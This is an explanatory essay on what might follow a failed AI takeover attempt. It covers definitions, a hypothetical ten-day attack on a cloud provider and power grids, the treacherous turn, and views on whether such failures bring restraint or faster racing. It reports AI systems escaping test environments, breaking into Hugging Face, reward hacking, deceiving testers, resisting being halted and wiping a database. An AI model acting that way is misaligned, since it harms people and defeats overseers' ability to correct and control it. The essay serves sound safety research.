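# What would follow a failed AI takeover attempt

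## What counts as a failed takeover attempt

In a failed AI takeover attempt, an AI system tries to take lasting power from human institutions, but those institutions stay in charge. Nobody has recorded such an attempt, so any example has to be hypothetical.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to manage cloud servers. One night, copies of the agent seize administrator accounts at a large cloud provider, lock the staff out and use the captured machines to run more copies. When engineers begin cutting connections, the copies break into the control systems of electricity grids and payment processors in several countries and switch parts of them off, which slows the engineers down. Hospitals run on generators, shops take only cash, and some people die because of the outages. Grid operators switch to manual control, governments order the provider's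 data centers off the network, and on the tenth day technicians cut power to the last machines where they can find the agent. Parliaments, courts and armies have kept working throughout, but nobody yet knows whether a copy survives elsewhere.

Most work on AI risk concerns how to prevent something like this ten-day attack. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that very little of it deals with what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. As a result, the terminology is unsettled.

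### The basic terms

The agent in the ten-day attack is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such goals can arise by accident when training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers had in mind, or when a model draws the wrong lesson from good examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus survey of the research, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Goal" here describes behavior and implies no view on whether AI systems have experiences.

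Most misalignment does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system does not try to gain influence or keep what it has. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when operators tried to take back control of the grid. Carlsmith expects capable planning systems to tend toward such behavior because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective, including slightly flawed ones.

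A *takeover attempt* is action by a misaligned AI aimed at taking lasting power from human institutions, which is narrower than power-seeking in general. An AI that grabs a few servers to finish a job does not meet this definition. Holding a cloud provider against its owners' will, and disabling power grids to keep control of it, looks much more like a takeover attempt.

A *failed attempt* is a takeover attempt that ends with human institutions still in charge, however much damage it does. In Carlsmith's argument, such events fall between the fourth and fifth premises. The fourth is that some deployed AI systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. If the fourth comes true but the fifth does not, people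 have stopped the systems, which Carlsmith calls "correction", though possibly after enormous harm.

A failed attempt might also be a *warning shot*, though writers define the term differently. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses it only for an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment. He set the threshold at changing the minds of more than half of the skeptics. A commenter objected that COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for pandemics by this standard. Carlsmith applies the term to the misbehavior itself, when people catch and correct it in comparatively weak systems, and *Preparing for a warning shot* applies it to any public display of misalignment short of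 an existential catastrophe.

Kokotajlo's definition counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes minds, which makes it true by definition that warning shots change minds. Whether they do is one of the things people most want to find out. A better definition covers any harmful or alarming but survivable event that gives people evidence of a larger danger, whether or not they act on it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, similarly separates the question of whether a warning shot will occur from the question of whether it will lead to effective action. One of its conditions for success is that people perceive AI as the cause. If the world blamed the ten-day attack on ordinary hackers, the attack would still be a failed takeover attempt, but it would hardly be a warning.

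### Misuse, accidents and cheating

If investigators discovered that a criminal gang had told the agent to do everything it did, the blackouts would count as *misuse*, and the search for a remedy would shift from the model's training toward the people who had access to it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also lists misuse as a separate danger from loss of control to a misaligned AI. How much the AI did by itself does not determine whether an event is misuse. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a 2025 cyber operation, partly disrupted by the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI agent carried out most of the work autonomously, and the essay still classifies it as misuse. Some cases are mixed. Someone could deliberately instruct an AI to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that it deserves freedom. If the AI then sought power that this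 person never meant it to have, the misuse would have become a takeover attempt.

An accident can also cause blackouts in several countries. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and Carlsmith's example of an AI that loses money on the stock market illustrates the difference. If the system was trying to make money and misjudged a share price, it lacked competence, but its objective was fine. Gruetzemacher describes a more alarming case, in which many AI agents automatically compete for resources and drain electricity or financial liquidity before any human can step in. People without power could not tell this from the ten-day attack, but it would be quite different for engineers, because a runaway interaction stops once they break the link between the systems, whereas a hostile AI adapts to what they do.

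Of the behaviors that resemble a takeover attempt, reckless cheating is the hardest to distinguish from one. *Reward hacking* means finding an unintended shortcut that scores well on a test or in training without doing what the designers wanted. Shortcuts can involve deception, and could in principle involve breaking into other people's computers. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's question described an extreme case, in which an AI set on controlling its own reward signal violently seizes whatever it needs to break through its operators' barriers, then does nothing more. The harm might be immense, but this is not a takeover attempt, because the AI has no use for lasting power over anyone. For the first several days, though, nobody could know that. Observers have to infer an AI's aims from its behavior, and the same break-in can serve a test score or a bid for power. The same difficulty applies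 to the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

### Where failed attempts sit within loss of control

Policy documents use the term *loss of control* more often than *takeover*. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher bases his framework on the distinction between those two cases. Only work done beforehand can help if regaining control is impossible, while governments need a plan for the response if it is "extremely costly". A damaging failed attempt belongs in the "extremely costly" category, since people do regain control but suffer heavy losses in doing so.

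Gruetzemacher's "extremely costly" half does not exactly match failed takeover attempts. An attempt that a laboratory catches early and stops with little effort or damage is not loss of control in this sense. The "extremely costly" half also includes accidental loss of control, such as gradually becoming dependent on AI systems that people are no longer willing to switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "passive" loss of control and largely sets it aside.

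Other definitions would classify the ten-day attack differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The attack might well have met that requirement on its third day, but by the tenth there was a clear path. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, under which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably covers past incidents, such as a model cheating on a test or a coding AI wiping a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. They worry that loose definitions will lead to false alarms and make real warning signs harder to recognize.

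Their own proposal grades events by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that is relatively easy to contain. "Strict" loss of control means maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. "Bounded" loss of control lies between the two and covers great damage or suffering that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The bounded class starts at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a figure adapted from the US Department of Homeland Security's threshold for national-level events. Losses from the ten-day attack would almost certainly exceed that amount.

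Stix and colleagues also searched 130 works for scenarios of this kind. They found 40 that meet some official definition of loss of control, and only 12 with an outcome concrete enough to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction. Detailed accounts of a takeover that fails partway are scarce, even in fiction and thought experiments, so anyone estimating the cost of one has very little evidence to use.

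### Three ways to fail

In a *premature attempt*, an AI tries to take over when its chance of success is low, although the chance might have been higher later. Kokotajlo described an AI with little to gain from waiting, which tries to escape and conquer despite knowing that it has only a 1% chance, gets part of the way and fails. He gave something like this about a 5% probability of happening. An AI might also make a premature attempt because it misjudges its odds.

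A takeover attempt can succeed in one place and fail elsewhere. Kokotajlo imagines an AI about as smart as a very smart human politician that tries to take over the world but gets only as far as North Korea before others stop it. The local government has fallen, so "human institutions still in charge" has to mean in charge of the world at large. If the AI kept the country, the attempt would be unfinished rather than failed. Uneven abilities could lead to a similar failure without any territory changing hands. One commenter imagined an AI powerful enough to be dangerous that doesn't understand that it runs on a physical machine. It might destroy the data center that hosts it, or see no reason to make backups.

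People can also stop an attempt while the AI is still preparing, before it has taken anything that matters. Carlsmith's mild example is a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A more serious example, proposed as an adequate warning shot in an answer to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, is catching a model in the act of copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) while clearly subverting security measures. According to the same answer, some versions of this would look more benign and would not be adequate. That seems right. Attempts stopped this early do the least damage, but they are generally weak evidence because they leave the most room to argue that no takeover was under way.

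The categories overlap. The ten-day attack won control of a cloud provider but gained nothing else that lasted, and it may also have come too soon.

### The aftermath and the disagreement about it

The aftermath of an attempt has four stages. *Containment* cuts the AI off from the computers, networks and power it needs to act, by anything from isolating a few machines to shutting down infrastructure. *Neutralization* removes the contained AI and any surviving copies, so that people can safely lift the containment. *Recovery* restores the services, supplies and government disrupted by the attack and by the measures that stopped it. *Political response* is what governments, companies and voters then do about AI, which could range from a ban to increased funding.

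Gruetzemacher adapted the stages of containment, neutralization and recovery from the standard cycle for handling computer security incidents. On the tenth day of the hypothetical attack, only containment is in place, and only if the technicians have found every machine that holds a copy of the AI. If they restore the network while a dormant copy survives, they may have to contain it again. The harm can also continue after the AI is cut off, since a power grid can stay down after the attack ends. Ministers would face demands to act by the second morning, while the technical response was still under way.

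There are three main views on what would follow a failed takeover attempt. The first is that failed attempts will be rare and teach little because, as Kokotajlo argued in 2020, the range between an AI too weak to frighten people and one too capable to fail is very narrow, and an AI inside it would probably wait. The second is that flawed or overconfident systems will strike first and fail, and that the shock will lead to lasting limits on AI that burden its makers. The third is that the race to build more powerful AI would resume or speed up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for this view, in which the harm from a catastrophe that hits every competitor equally cancels out of the decision to race. The three views differ on whether a misaligned AI would strike before it is strong enough to succeed, how much damage it could do, and whether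 people could stop it for certain and repair the damage. They also differ on whether people would take related AI models out of service, how long public anger and political restraint would last, and whether a later catastrophe would become more or less likely.

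## The view that failed attempts will be rare and teach little

People who hold this view doubt that anything like the ten-day attack will happen. They expect an AI that can seize a cloud provider and black out several countries to either win or wait until it is strong enough to win. If an AI did strike too early and lose, they think people would blame that AI's particular flaws, perhaps its clumsiness or poor safeguards, and then build a more capable one. The claims that failed attempts will be rare and that they will teach little rest on different arguments, so someone could accept one without the other.

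### The narrow range

In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2020, Kokotajlo argued that few AIs would ever be strong enough to frighten people yet too weak to take over, and that those few would probably wait for a better chance.

The idea that a misaligned AI would wait appears earlier, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. In one example, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving helpful answers and earning money, but later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. If people could still stop it, it might hide the idea until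 they no longer could, and meanwhile its developers would see only an assistant that keeps improving.

One commenter replying to Kokotajlo's question challenged the narrow range by asking whether anything similar is true of humans. Killing or terrifying a lot of people takes far less ability than taking over a country. The commenter therefore expected plenty of alarming behavior from AIs that were far from able to take over, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting.

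Kokotajlo did not dispute that such things would happen. He thought skeptics would dismiss them, calling the embezzler one bad apple and pointing out that most AIs behave as intended. The two mostly disagreed about how many skeptics an event has to persuade. Kokotajlo's standard was more than half, and he agreed that smaller incidents could more easily persuade, say, 10%. He also conceded that a series of minor events might win over most skeptics as well as one great shock could, and that this was much more likely.

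That concession weakens the argument as a reason to expect no warnings. It does less to weaken the claim that failed takeover attempts will be rare, because an AI that can kill thousands of people but can't keep control of a country has no obvious reason to try to take one over. The commenter's forecast also supports that claim. He or she thought developers would gradually eliminate the visible failures until the only ones left came from patient, treacherous AIs. Every incident before then would be survivable, and none would have to be a takeover attempt.

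How long AIs stay in this range depends on how fast they improve. Crossing it might take ten years or ten weeks. Critics of the narrow-range argument say that people constantly deceive each other and get caught, so we should expect to catch AIs too, unless their abilities jump suddenly. Some defenders answer that copies of one model could hold back together and then all defect at once, so no clumsy copy would give the others away.

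In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that the company was testing on cybersecurity tasks, with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, and that the main differences were that the models did not aim to take over fully or see humans as obstacles.

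The attack supports the commenter's point, since AIs did something seriously alarming without being able to take over much. It is weak evidence about whether an AI that did want power would wait, because these agents seem to have been after a test score. Christiano also thinks that a swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If he is right, the gap between the first alarming break-in and an attempt with a real chance could be little more than a year. Many people who follow AI would put the date much later.

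### Lessons about weaker AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think people would learn the wrong lesson from an AI disaster they survived. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outthinks humans across the board, would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. They conclude that a disaster people survive would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI, and that people would respond to that AI rather than to the danger from superintelligence.

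Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to create a biological weapon. AI companies might say that bad users were the real danger all along, and that they must now hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies might say that it was too stupid to notice and that the answer is a smarter one. Either response would speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. Their example involves misuse, but a company could make the same excuse after a failed takeover attempt. The company behind the ten-day attack could say that a more intelligent agent would have understood what its operators wanted.

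Bostrom described how people might conclude from good evidence that smarter AI is safer. A driverless truck crashes, or a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators blame the AI's poor judgment. Engineers then build systems with better judgment, and accidents fall. After this happens enough times, everyone has data supporting that conclusion. The trend is real, but it reverses once an AI is smart enough to gain from hiding its aims.

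He also raised the stranger possibility that an AI might malfunction on purpose, in some interesting or reassuring way, expecting its developers to shut it down. If they believed they had learned something from the failure, they might put more trust in the AI's successor, which could have similar goals. Nobody has shown an AI doing this. The possibility is a reason for investigators to be careful about what they infer from a failed attempt, but it would be a poor reason to ignore one.

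Some of the reaction to the Hugging Face attack fits the prediction well. The company could not use the leading American models in its defense, so it turned to Chinese ones. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treats the alliance mostly as lobbying for open-source models. Other people were reassured that the agents had done little harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this to deciding that a hurricane is mild because its first cloud brought only light rain.

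### Apollo 1 and retraining

Even people who want to learn the right lesson may be unable to. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Apollo 1, a spacecraft whose cabin caught fire during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, killing all three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the likely cause to a copper wire near a leaky cooling line, where a door had worn away the wire's insulation. They also knew that the fire was so deadly because the cabin held pure oxygen and flammable materials, and because the crew had to release the air pressure before opening the hatch, using controls that were behind the flames. NASA built a new spacecraft and went on to land on the Moon in six of seven attempts.

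AI developers, by contrast, train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs improve, rather than designing its behavior part by part. Nobody can yet tell from the weights why a model behaves as it does. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, when a model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding the fault. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which it had led to psychosis and suicide. They compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realizing that mercury poisoning is the cause.

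The comparison slightly overstates NASA's certainty. The supplement's main text says NASA worked out "exactly" what went wrong, but its footnote says "probably". NASA didn't need certainty, because engineers who know what made a fire lethal can make the next one survivable, whatever starts it. AI developers might similarly learn a lot from an investigation that showed which safeguards had failed, even if it never explained the model's inner workings.

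They can sometimes find a cause as well. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* traces the 2026 break-ins to a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a task hundreds of times, a program checks each final answer, and training reinforces every step of the attempts that got it right. Because the program checks only the final answer, training reinforces a correct attempt that cheated as strongly as an honest one.

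This diagnosis identifies something developers could change, but they may not know what to change it to. Christiano and Wiblin report that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. NASA, by contrast, had a repair that worked as well as a probable cause.

### Whether small alarms dull the response

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that early warnings can make the public less likely to heed later ones. In *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they name this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, while the technology is still too weak to justify it, and other people correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the alarm becomes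 reasonable, they dismiss it again out of habit.

By 2025 there was a fair amount of evidence for this view. Models had lied to the researchers testing them, and one built by the company Sakana AI had tried to modify its own code to get more time for a task. Years earlier, people had said that the world would surely take notice if an AI was caught lying to its creators or trying to escape. When it happened, the authors write, the response was "a collective shrug". They admit that these cases were about as unworrying as such cases can be, since they were rare and mostly took place in contrived experiments. But they doubt that visible harm will increase in proportion to AI's progress toward superintelligence.

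The response in 2026 was substantial. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including several chief scientists, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) describes anxiety about AI as at an all-time high after the Hugging Face attack, although the article cites no poll and also mentions worries about jobs and data centers. A journalist writing in DT Next's *Loss of control* had heard Soares's argument in May but considered it premature, and wrote about it only after the break-ins. Soares called the attack "GPT's first felony" and possibly a "big moment".

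Forecasters had expected little of this. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares argued that the weak response to COVID-19 left little reason to hope for a sensible response to AI. A reader replied with a prediction market that gave a 7% chance of some prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The 2026 letter looks like a candidate for that event, though some of its signatories had been worried for years.

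So repeated incidents do not always weaken the response, at least when the next incident is much worse than the last. They may still weaken it when each incident is only slightly worse, the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares describe. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* takes a middle position, calling the attack a warning shot that caused international concern but still received too little attention.

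### What to do, and what would count against the view

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should act on the evidence that already exists and prepare now for any clearer warning. They accept that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in several governments had decided beforehand what they wanted. They compare this to the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw their chance. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the same point from personal experience. Its author had spent years working out what various AI abilities would imply, so ChatGPT was enough to set off a long chain of conclusions.

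Preparation of this kind is worth having even if warnings are common. The advice not to wait for a warning depends more on the view being right, since someone who expected a clear and timely one could reasonably save some political effort for it. Several readers of Soares's 2022 essay thought he was too pessimistic about governments, citing the response to September 11, the work to fix the Y2K computer bug, the asteroid tracking system and the Nunn-Lugar program, which helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a much harder problem than any of these.

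It would be hard to maintain that weak AIs will wait until they are stronger if they repeatedly tried to take lasting power while hopelessly weak, and left records showing that this was their aim. An absence of such attempts would be much weaker evidence for the view, because we would also see none if no AI wanted power. The view also holds that only a narrow range of capability lets an AI do catastrophic damage but not hold power against governments. That claim would look wrong if AIs spent many years in that range.

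The claim about lessons is easier to test. It would count against the claim if a government that had shown little concern about superintelligence responded to an accident with a weaker AI by placing costly limits on stronger ones. A good response from a government that was already prepared would not count against it, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a government might respond well. The Apollo 1 comparison would fail if developers traced a dangerous behavior to its cause and removed it, and the behavior did not return in later, more capable models.

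## The view that failed attempts are likely and would bring restraint

People who hold this view doubt that every AI would have the sense to wait until it was strong enough to win. If many AIs of uneven quality wanted power, the one that most overrated its chances would probably strike first and lose. Everyone else could then point to a real failed attempt, and governments act on failures more readily than on predictions.

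### The rashest AI goes first

The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024). The title refers to a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his teammates are still planning an attack, he charges in alone and gets them all killed.

The argument starts from the fact that intelligent agents often lack good judgment. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy, and an AI could similarly be brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at geopolitics. An AI planning a takeover has to predict how the whole world would respond, and it can't experiment much without exposing itself. Even capable AIs would therefore disagree widely about when they were ready.

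titotal illustrates this with a simple simulation. A thousand AIs are secretly preparing to take over, and each needs ten years to reach, say, an 80% chance of winning. None of them knows this figure, so each has to guess it. The guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, which puts about two thirds of them between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks when its own guess runs out. The date of the first attack then depends only on the lowest guess, however good the others are. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years, and never close to ten.

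Cutting the number of AIs to ten moved the most likely date to 7.5 years, which is still too early. If each AI is as likely to guess too high as too low, the first to attack will be ready only if they all guessed too high. The chance of that is about one in 1,000 with ten AIs and one in eight with three.

In another version, developers release the AIs one after another over five years. The later AIs need less preparation and forecast more accurately, but the earlier, weaker ones have a head start. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker strikes 7.6 years too soon.

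Patient AIs did win in one version, where releases were spread over 50 years and the preparation an AI needed fell from 100 years to one. The early AIs were overconfident, but even so their plans took so long that better AIs overtook them. When titotal lowered the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

titotal warns readers not to treat any of these numbers as predictions. The most doubtful assumption is that the AIs make independent mistakes. A few companies train the leading models, and thousands of copies of one model would probably share its blind spots. They might all attack too early, or all hold back. What matters is how many AIs differ in judgment, which could be much closer to ten than to a thousand. titotal counts successive versions of a model as separate AIs, which is fair only if retraining changes how they judge their chances.

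The first failure could also prompt attacks by AIs that were still waiting. In a fictional story by titotal, an AI building a car factory kills several people to hide a secret biological laboratory in the basement. When the news breaks, dozens of apparently well-behaved AIs expect to be found out and attack at once, and people stop all of them. Years later, after another AI's failed supervirus has killed several thousand people, the major military powers ban almost all AI development. The story gives a reason to think that failed attempts might come in clusters, so governments facing something like the ten-day attack could not assume that other AIs would hold back.

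On this argument, people are fairly safe whether AIs that want power are common or rare. If they are common, clumsy attacks will expose them. If they are rare, there may be no warning, but plenty of trustworthy AIs will be available to help people. The dangerous case is in between, with a handful of capable AIs that all want power and judge their chances well.

### Why a failure might move governments

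*Preparing for a warning shot* gives the political reasons to expect restraint. Governments are mostly built to react, and ministers have trouble justifying costs imposed on an industry because of an abstract, unlikely danger. After a failed attempt, campaigners could ask officials to respond to something that happened rather than to a forecast, and a wider range of people would understand the request. Pauses, limits on releasing models and compulsory oversight might then become open to discussion, even if they had looked impossible a month before.

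Some industry leaders describe their position similarly. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that much more significant action might eventually be right but would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". A failed takeover attempt would provide such evidence.

titotal expects a strong reaction even to a modest death toll, citing airport security after September 11 and the decline of nuclear power after Chernobyl. The AI would not even have to be hostile. A military drone that mistook paintball players for soldiers could turn the public against AI, and titotal doubts that people would care if the manufacturer called it a glitch. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect companies to use exactly that sort of explanation to keep going. Both predictions could come true, if the public blames AI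 in general while companies persuade lawmakers to deal only with the particular fault.

The reaction to the Hugging Face attack gives this view some support. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the attack had already rattled Washington when alarm about AI became bipartisan that September. Until then, most of the backlash had concerned lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. But the attack wasn't the only cause, since the alarm spread the day after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Alarm also may not lead to laws that cost developers money.

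Governments that wait for a crisis before acting can still respond late. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recalls that key governments hesitated over COVID-19 despite early warning signs. They were unsure how the virus spread and failed to see that the outbreak had already crossed a threshold. Blackouts in several countries would be hard to miss, but a slower loss of control would be easier to overlook. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* suggests that loss of control would come gradually and then suddenly, without a grid failure at the start. The institute has proposed a framework for tracking warning shots and reporting them to policymakers in time.

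### Deciding in advance, and the temptation to exaggerate

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the response to one could be good or bad, so a little work beforehand might make a large difference. Its main proposal is to decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of incident.

The essay compares this to making commitments behind a partial veil of ignorance, a term from political philosophy for choosing rules before you know how they will affect you. Companies might agree now on what evidence would require them to withdraw a model, because none of them knows whose model will cause the first disaster. After an incident, the company responsible would have a strong incentive to argue that stronger evidence is needed. Committing in advance could also protect against panic. After the Hugging Face attack, one reader commented that people working on AI safety might have been in a better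 position if more of them had read the essay.

Anyone who believes that a failed attempt would bring restraint has a motive to exaggerate weak evidence, or even to stage an incident. The essay says that serious work on warning shots should explicitly discourage people from manufacturing them. It also notes a complaint that AI companies already exaggerate their reports of misalignment, and suggests that researchers who think the danger is very high may play up ambiguous results, perhaps without realizing it. Exaggerating or faking evidence would be self-defeating as well as dishonest, because one exposed fake would make the next real incident easier to dismiss.

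In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore writes that people on her own side have often told her "we just have to hope for warning shots". She criticizes this passive hope as a fantasy of easy, free support, in which a small disaster proves people worried about AI right and everyone does as they suggest.

### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith also expects warning shots. Weaker AIs are worse at foreseeing when people will catch them, and easier to correct once caught. Researchers will probably try to provoke power-seeking in test environments they are confident they can control. If AIs in these tests lie, break out or gain unauthorized access, he thinks people should be very worried, because the same training methods may be producing the same tendencies in stronger models.

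Other things being equal, he would prefer these warnings to come early, when the AI involved is easier to control and researchers and governments have more time to work out what the warnings mean. But early warnings tend to be less convincing.

In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued that if progress is gradual, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same way. Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be overoptimistic.

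One of his reservations is that attention may not produce a solution. Developers could correct an AI's behavior without changing its goals. Penalties for lying, like the penalties for cheating that Christiano and Wiblin describe, may only teach it to avoid detection. A failed takeover attempt could therefore lead to a huge research effort that still leaves developers with models that behave well only when someone is checking.

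He also expects more capable AIs to give fewer warnings, whether or not they are any safer, because they can better predict which attempts people will catch. A few quiet years after a failed attempt could then look like success. In the extreme case, any AI that understood enough to see why power is useful would also understand enough to avoid getting caught. The period of clumsy attempts might then be very short, or never happen, even if AI improved slowly. The Leeroy Jenkins principle depends on at least one AI wanting power before it has learned caution.

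Carlsmith adds that some developers might continue even after everyone understood the danger. He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, but climate change was still getting worse when he wrote in 2021.

### Low competence on both sides

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) argues that most stories about AI disasters assume too much competence. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In the best-known stories, a brilliant AI defeats reasonably capable defenders, perhaps because the writers want to persuade skeptics that even a capable civilization could lose. The essay considers whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilization that handles new technology badly.

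Its examples come from the AI industry. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the reward signal for a model in training. Human raters had been giving very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email account. It began deleting her messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand.

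Failed attempts are more likely if AIs are incompetent, but a premature attempt is also more likely to succeed if the defenders are incompetent. In one of the essay's scenarios, AIs only slightly more capable than people work with human sympathizers on a supervirus. A competent society would stop this slow, partly public work, but the people who notice it have no power, and those in power are busy or have decided that the worry is overblown. An attempt that titotal would consider premature could therefore still succeed.

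The essay also casts doubt on the claim that failed attempts would bring restraint. It predicts that people will ignore or play down early warnings, possibly including deaths, and that companies will reject safety measures that add 2% to their costs. A commenter on *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* similarly expects many managers to work around a faulty AI rather than admit that adopting it was a mistake.

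Two readers of the low-competence essay were more hopeful. One hoped for a near miss with severe damage, which would make organizations more careful and therefore more competent. The other pointed out that AI research depends on many things working. Mediocre AIs might fill the internet with scams and sabotaged code, or disrupt the factories that make advanced chips, until large-scale AI development stopped without anyone deciding to stop it.

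titotal's practical advice holds up even if governments respond badly. If the first attacks will come from AIs that people can beat, it makes sense to prepare to beat them. titotal complains that people worried about AI give this little thought because they assume any serious opponent would be unbeatable. Monitoring and defenses would limit the damage from a premature attempt, and might also decide whether it fails.

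### What would count against the view

A long period without takeover attempts would do little to settle whether this view is right, as with the first view. The Leeroy Jenkins principle would look much weaker if investigators found that many different models had been hiding plans to take power for years and none had acted rashly. A well-prepared first attempt that nearly succeeded would also count against it. So would tests showing that different models make the same errors when estimating their chances of success, because the rashest AI would then be only slightly more rash than the others.

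The claim that a failed attempt would bring restraint would look wrong if an attempt killed many people, nobody disputed that an AI was responsible, and governments still imposed no limits that burdened developers. A weak response to a minor or confusing incident would be weaker evidence against the claim. But supporters need to say beforehand how bad an event would have to be. Otherwise, they could explain away any weak response by saying the warning was too small.

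## The view that the race would resume or speed up

Governments could take the ten-day attack seriously, draw the right lesson from it and still keep building more powerful AI, because each would worry about what its rivals would do if it stopped. On this view, their fear of falling behind would last longer than their fear of another attack, and might even increase as they grew more afraid of an attack.

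People in the United States already talk about AI as a race with China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In their judgment, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

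### Why shared ruin may not deter anyone

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) makes the most precise argument for this view. Economists usually expect great uncertainty to slow a technology race, because a firm that waits can let its rival make the expensive mistakes. But waiting doesn't protect a firm if its rival's mistake would ruin everyone.

In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game then ends. Five quantities determine what each state can expect:

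- V is the value of a working AGI, which rises and falls at random over time.
- I is what the leader spends to build and deploy it, and can't get back.
- S is the follower's share of V. In the main case it is close to zero, so the winner takes all.
- π is the probability that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intended.
- D is the loss that each state suffers if the AGI is misaligned.

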